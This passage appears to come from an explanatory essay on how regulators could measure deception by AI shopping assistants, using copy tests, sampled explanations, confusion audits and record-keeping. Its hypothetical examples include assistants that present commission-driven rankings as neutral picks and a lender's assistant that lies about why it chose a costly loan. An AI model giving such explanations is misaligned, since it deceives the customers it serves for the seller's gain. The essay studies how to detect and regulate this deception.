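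The test doesn't show whether what people believed affected their choice. Kraft made a similar argument about its cheese, citing a survey in which only 1.7% of people said they would stop buying it if they knew about the lost calcium. The court still accepted that the claim was material, because buyers cared about calcium and the claim exaggerated how much the cheese contained. So the FTC may not have to show how many shoppers would have rejected laptop A.

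### From one explanation to a million

In 2002, a typical copy test for a common consumer product cost $20,000 to $50,000, not counting survey design. At the lower price, testing a million explanations one by one would cost $20 billion, so the FTC would have to test a sample.

A regulator could start with a random sample of the assistant's real conversations, or simulate conversations if it can't get the records. It would then sort the explanations by the claim they appear to make, using checkable features such as whether they state a cause or express a preference. From each group it would draw perhaps 40 explanations, write a control for each, and test them on people similar to the original readers. Having ten people read each of 40 explanations is better than having 400 people read one, because testing a single explanation would reveal little about the others in the group.

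Finally, the FTC would weight each result by the share of shoppers who received that kind of explanation. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| What the explanation does | Share of shoppers | Extra people misled (points) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says why the store chose the laptop | 50% | 28 | 14.0 |
| Calls the laptop "my pick" or similar | 30% | 16 | 4.8 |
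| Gives only facts about the laptop | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| Discloses the commission | 5% | 0 | 0.0 |
| All explanations | 100% | | 19.1 |

If each group's test were as precise as the one above, the 95% interval for the total would be about 15 to 23 points. The real interval would be somewhat wider because explanations within a group differ. A disclosure would probably leave fewer people mistaken than a recommendation alone, but the table counts its effect as zero because informing one shopper does not make up for misleading another.

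A language model could do most of the sorting, but people should check a sample of its work. The store's lawyers would dispute the grouping, because moving "my pick" into the facts-only group would change the total.

The FTC could avoid sorting by testing the assistant itself. Half the recruits would shop with the store's assistant, and the other half with a copy that was identical except for an instruction not to claim to know why the store picked a laptop. The e-book experiment compared versions of an assistant in much the same way. Each recruit would get explanations adapted to her own answers rather than a stranger's. But the store would have to provide the copy, and the recruits would lack the purchase history that the assistant uses with regular customers.

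### What a sample can miss

Average results can hide the worst cases of deception, and a random sample can miss them entirely. Suppose a lender's assistant falsely tells one borrower in 5,000 that it chose an expensive loan because no other lender would accept her. That is 200 people among a million borrowers, but a random sample of 2,000 conversations has about a 67% chance of including none of them. Investigators would have to search all the records for warning signs, such as very high interest rates or mentions of debt, and separately examine the conversations that contain them.

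An average can also hide the deception of vulnerable users. If first-time buyers are a tenth of the store's customers and the assistant misleads 60% of them but only 3% of everyone else, the overall rate is 8.7%. The store might escape liability on that figure even though it deceived most of its first-time buyers. The FTC can report first-time buyers' results separately if it can show that the store targeted them, which depends on knowing what information the assistant had about each shopper.

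Some assistants also change from week to week, while cases take years. The FTC filed a complaint in February 1981 against the maker of Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contained no aspirin despite its name. The hearings involved about thirty witnesses and 6,500 pages of transcript, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984). The FTC issued its final order in November 1984, and a third appeals court upheld it in *Thompson Medical Company, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Mikva, 1986). A store could replace its assistant's model many times during a case that long.

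A company that replaces its model is still responsible for the explanations the old one gave, and an order can cover more than the wording that led to it. The Kraft order covered calcium and nutrition claims for all the company's cheeses, including cheeses that had not appeared in the advertisements. An order against the laptop store could ban false claims about how it chooses products, however the next model words them. But the FTC might need a new sample of explanations to prove that the store had broken the order.

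The store may also be the only one with records of what its assistant told people. Sayyed, who wants evidence about each company's claims, suggests that the FTC gather some of it under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order companies to provide information. Researchers and consumer groups, who lack that power, can simulate conversations to see what the assistant might say, but they can't tell from these how often it said it to real customers.

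### Testing customers instead of explanations

Lauren Willis, a law professor who once litigated for the FTC, would judge companies by what their customers understand. She and her co-authors argue that analyzing every message is becoming unworkable when software writes different ones for different people. They propose "confusion audits", in which independent experts test a random sample of a company's customers on key facts about their purchases. A "confusion cap" would limit the share of customers who get those facts wrong.

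An auditor might ask 400 of the store's recent customers whether payments from sellers could affect its recommendations. If too many said no, the store would fail the audit, whatever its assistant had told each of them. The store could then rewrite the explanations, disclose the commissions more clearly or stop using commissions in the ranking.

This would give the store less reason to look for loopholes. When US regulators required banks to get customers' consent before charging certain overdraft fees, many banks confused or pestered customers until they agreed. Disclosures that work in a laboratory can also fail in a shop. In one experiment, a new mortgage form helped people tell whether a loan had a fixed rate, but not when the experimenter made small talk.

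Parts of American law already hold sellers responsible for whether customers understand. Drug companies must show that ordinary buyers can follow the directions before they sell certain medicines without a prescription. In a 1948 case that resembles the laptop example more closely, the SEC held that the investment adviser Arleen Hughes had to make sure her clients understood that she was selling them her own securities, even though they had signed an agreement.

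Applying a cap to all shopping assistants would go further than deception law usually does. An audit counts every mistaken customer, including the 18% in the copy test who assumed the ranking was neutral without the store's encouragement. It would also count people who didn't know. Congress would probably have to authorize such a rule, although the FTC could use an audit as evidence in an ordinary case.

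The cap would be hard to set. Willis and colleagues cite an experiment in which a credit card website added a slider that calculated the fee for transferring a balance. The share of people who realized there was a fee rose from about a third to nearly three-fifths. Even after that large improvement, more than two-fifths still did not know, so the site would have far exceeded a 10% cap. The simplest solution they suggest is to start with a high cap and lower it over time.

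A regulator could also hold every store to the standard of the best ones, but this would achieve little if all of them confused their customers. Willis and colleagues see this problem with payday loans, which borrowers often renew many times without expecting the total cost. They suggest comparing these lenders with other providers of short-term credit. For laptops, a regulator could compare assistants with ordinary search pages that label paid results.

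A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes several possible penalties in Willis's work. Regulators could use poor results to decide whom to investigate, or treat them as violations in themselves. Courts could also refuse to enforce contract terms that customers widely misunderstand. That would not help the laptop shopper, because her contract doesn't mention how the assistant chose the laptop, but a right to return the laptop might help her.

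### Cost and error

Willis wants companies to pay for the tests, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015). A sample of 400 customers gives almost the same precision for a company with ten million customers as for one with ten thousand, so the cost per customer is tiny for the companies that can do the most harm. For a small store, however, a $50,000 test could cost more than the store earns from its assistant. Regulators could exempt small stores or let them share a supplier's tests, provided the stores used the assistant in the same way.

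Many large companies already do similar research to increase sales. In a lawsuit over DirecTV's advertisements, the FTC said the company had tracked people's eyes and clicks before the case began and found that they focused on the headline price, not the fine print. A company with the money for such research could also test whether its customers understand what they are buying.

Measurement error is a more serious objection. Suppose the cap is 10% and a store's true rate of confusion is 9%. In a sample of 400 customers, the store would have roughly a one-in-four chance of exceeding the cap by chance. The regulator could require the whole 95% interval to lie above 10%, so that a store failed only if at least 54 of the 400 customers were mistaken. A store at 9% would then almost never fail, but some stores with true rates above 10% would pass.

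Some errors do not shrink with a larger sample. A customer who understood the commission in March may have forgotten it by June, so the auditor should ask soon after the purchase. If the store knew the survey date, it might also remind customers about commissions just beforehand, so the auditor should choose the date without telling the store.

Neither objection justifies demanding perfect tests. The FTC said in its 2002 document that a flawed copy test can still count as evidence if it is reliable and probative. In the Kraft case, the court advised the agency to adopt a consistent position on survey methods because advertisers and the FTC kept arguing about them. For assistants, the FTC could publish standard questions and model controls, which would also let stores know in advance how it would test them.

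### What the store should keep

All of these methods work better if the store keeps records. For each recommendation, it should save the products it considered, the information and weights used to rank them, any commissions, the model's version and instructions, and the explanation the shopper saw. If each record took up 10 kilobytes, a million would fill 10 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold.

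Several rules already require similar records. Regulation B generally makes lenders keep records of consumers' credit applications for 25 months. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires sellers to keep each "substantially different" advertisement and sales script for five years. That standard would work for an advertiser with a dozen scripts, but a store could dispute whether two of its assistant's explanations are substantially different, so it should keep them all. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but it does not list shopping assistants as high-risk.

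The substantiation requirement already gives a careful store a reason to keep records. If the store reruns its ranking only after the FTC complains, a favorable result might help show that the explanation was true, but not that the store had grounds for it at the time.

The strongest objection is privacy, because people tell assistants about their health, debts and families, and requiring stores to save every conversation would create a tempting target for thieves. Stores could keep the ranking data and explanations for everyone, remove names and sensitive details, and save full conversations only for a small random sample. This would make it harder to find out whether the assistant had exploited a particular person's weakness, so stores should also keep the full conversation when a customer complains.

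If a language model chose the laptop, even complete records may not show why. An investigator would have to run the saved request again, with and without the commission, which is possible only if the same model still exists. The store could require its supplier to preserve each version of the model for as long as the store must keep its records.
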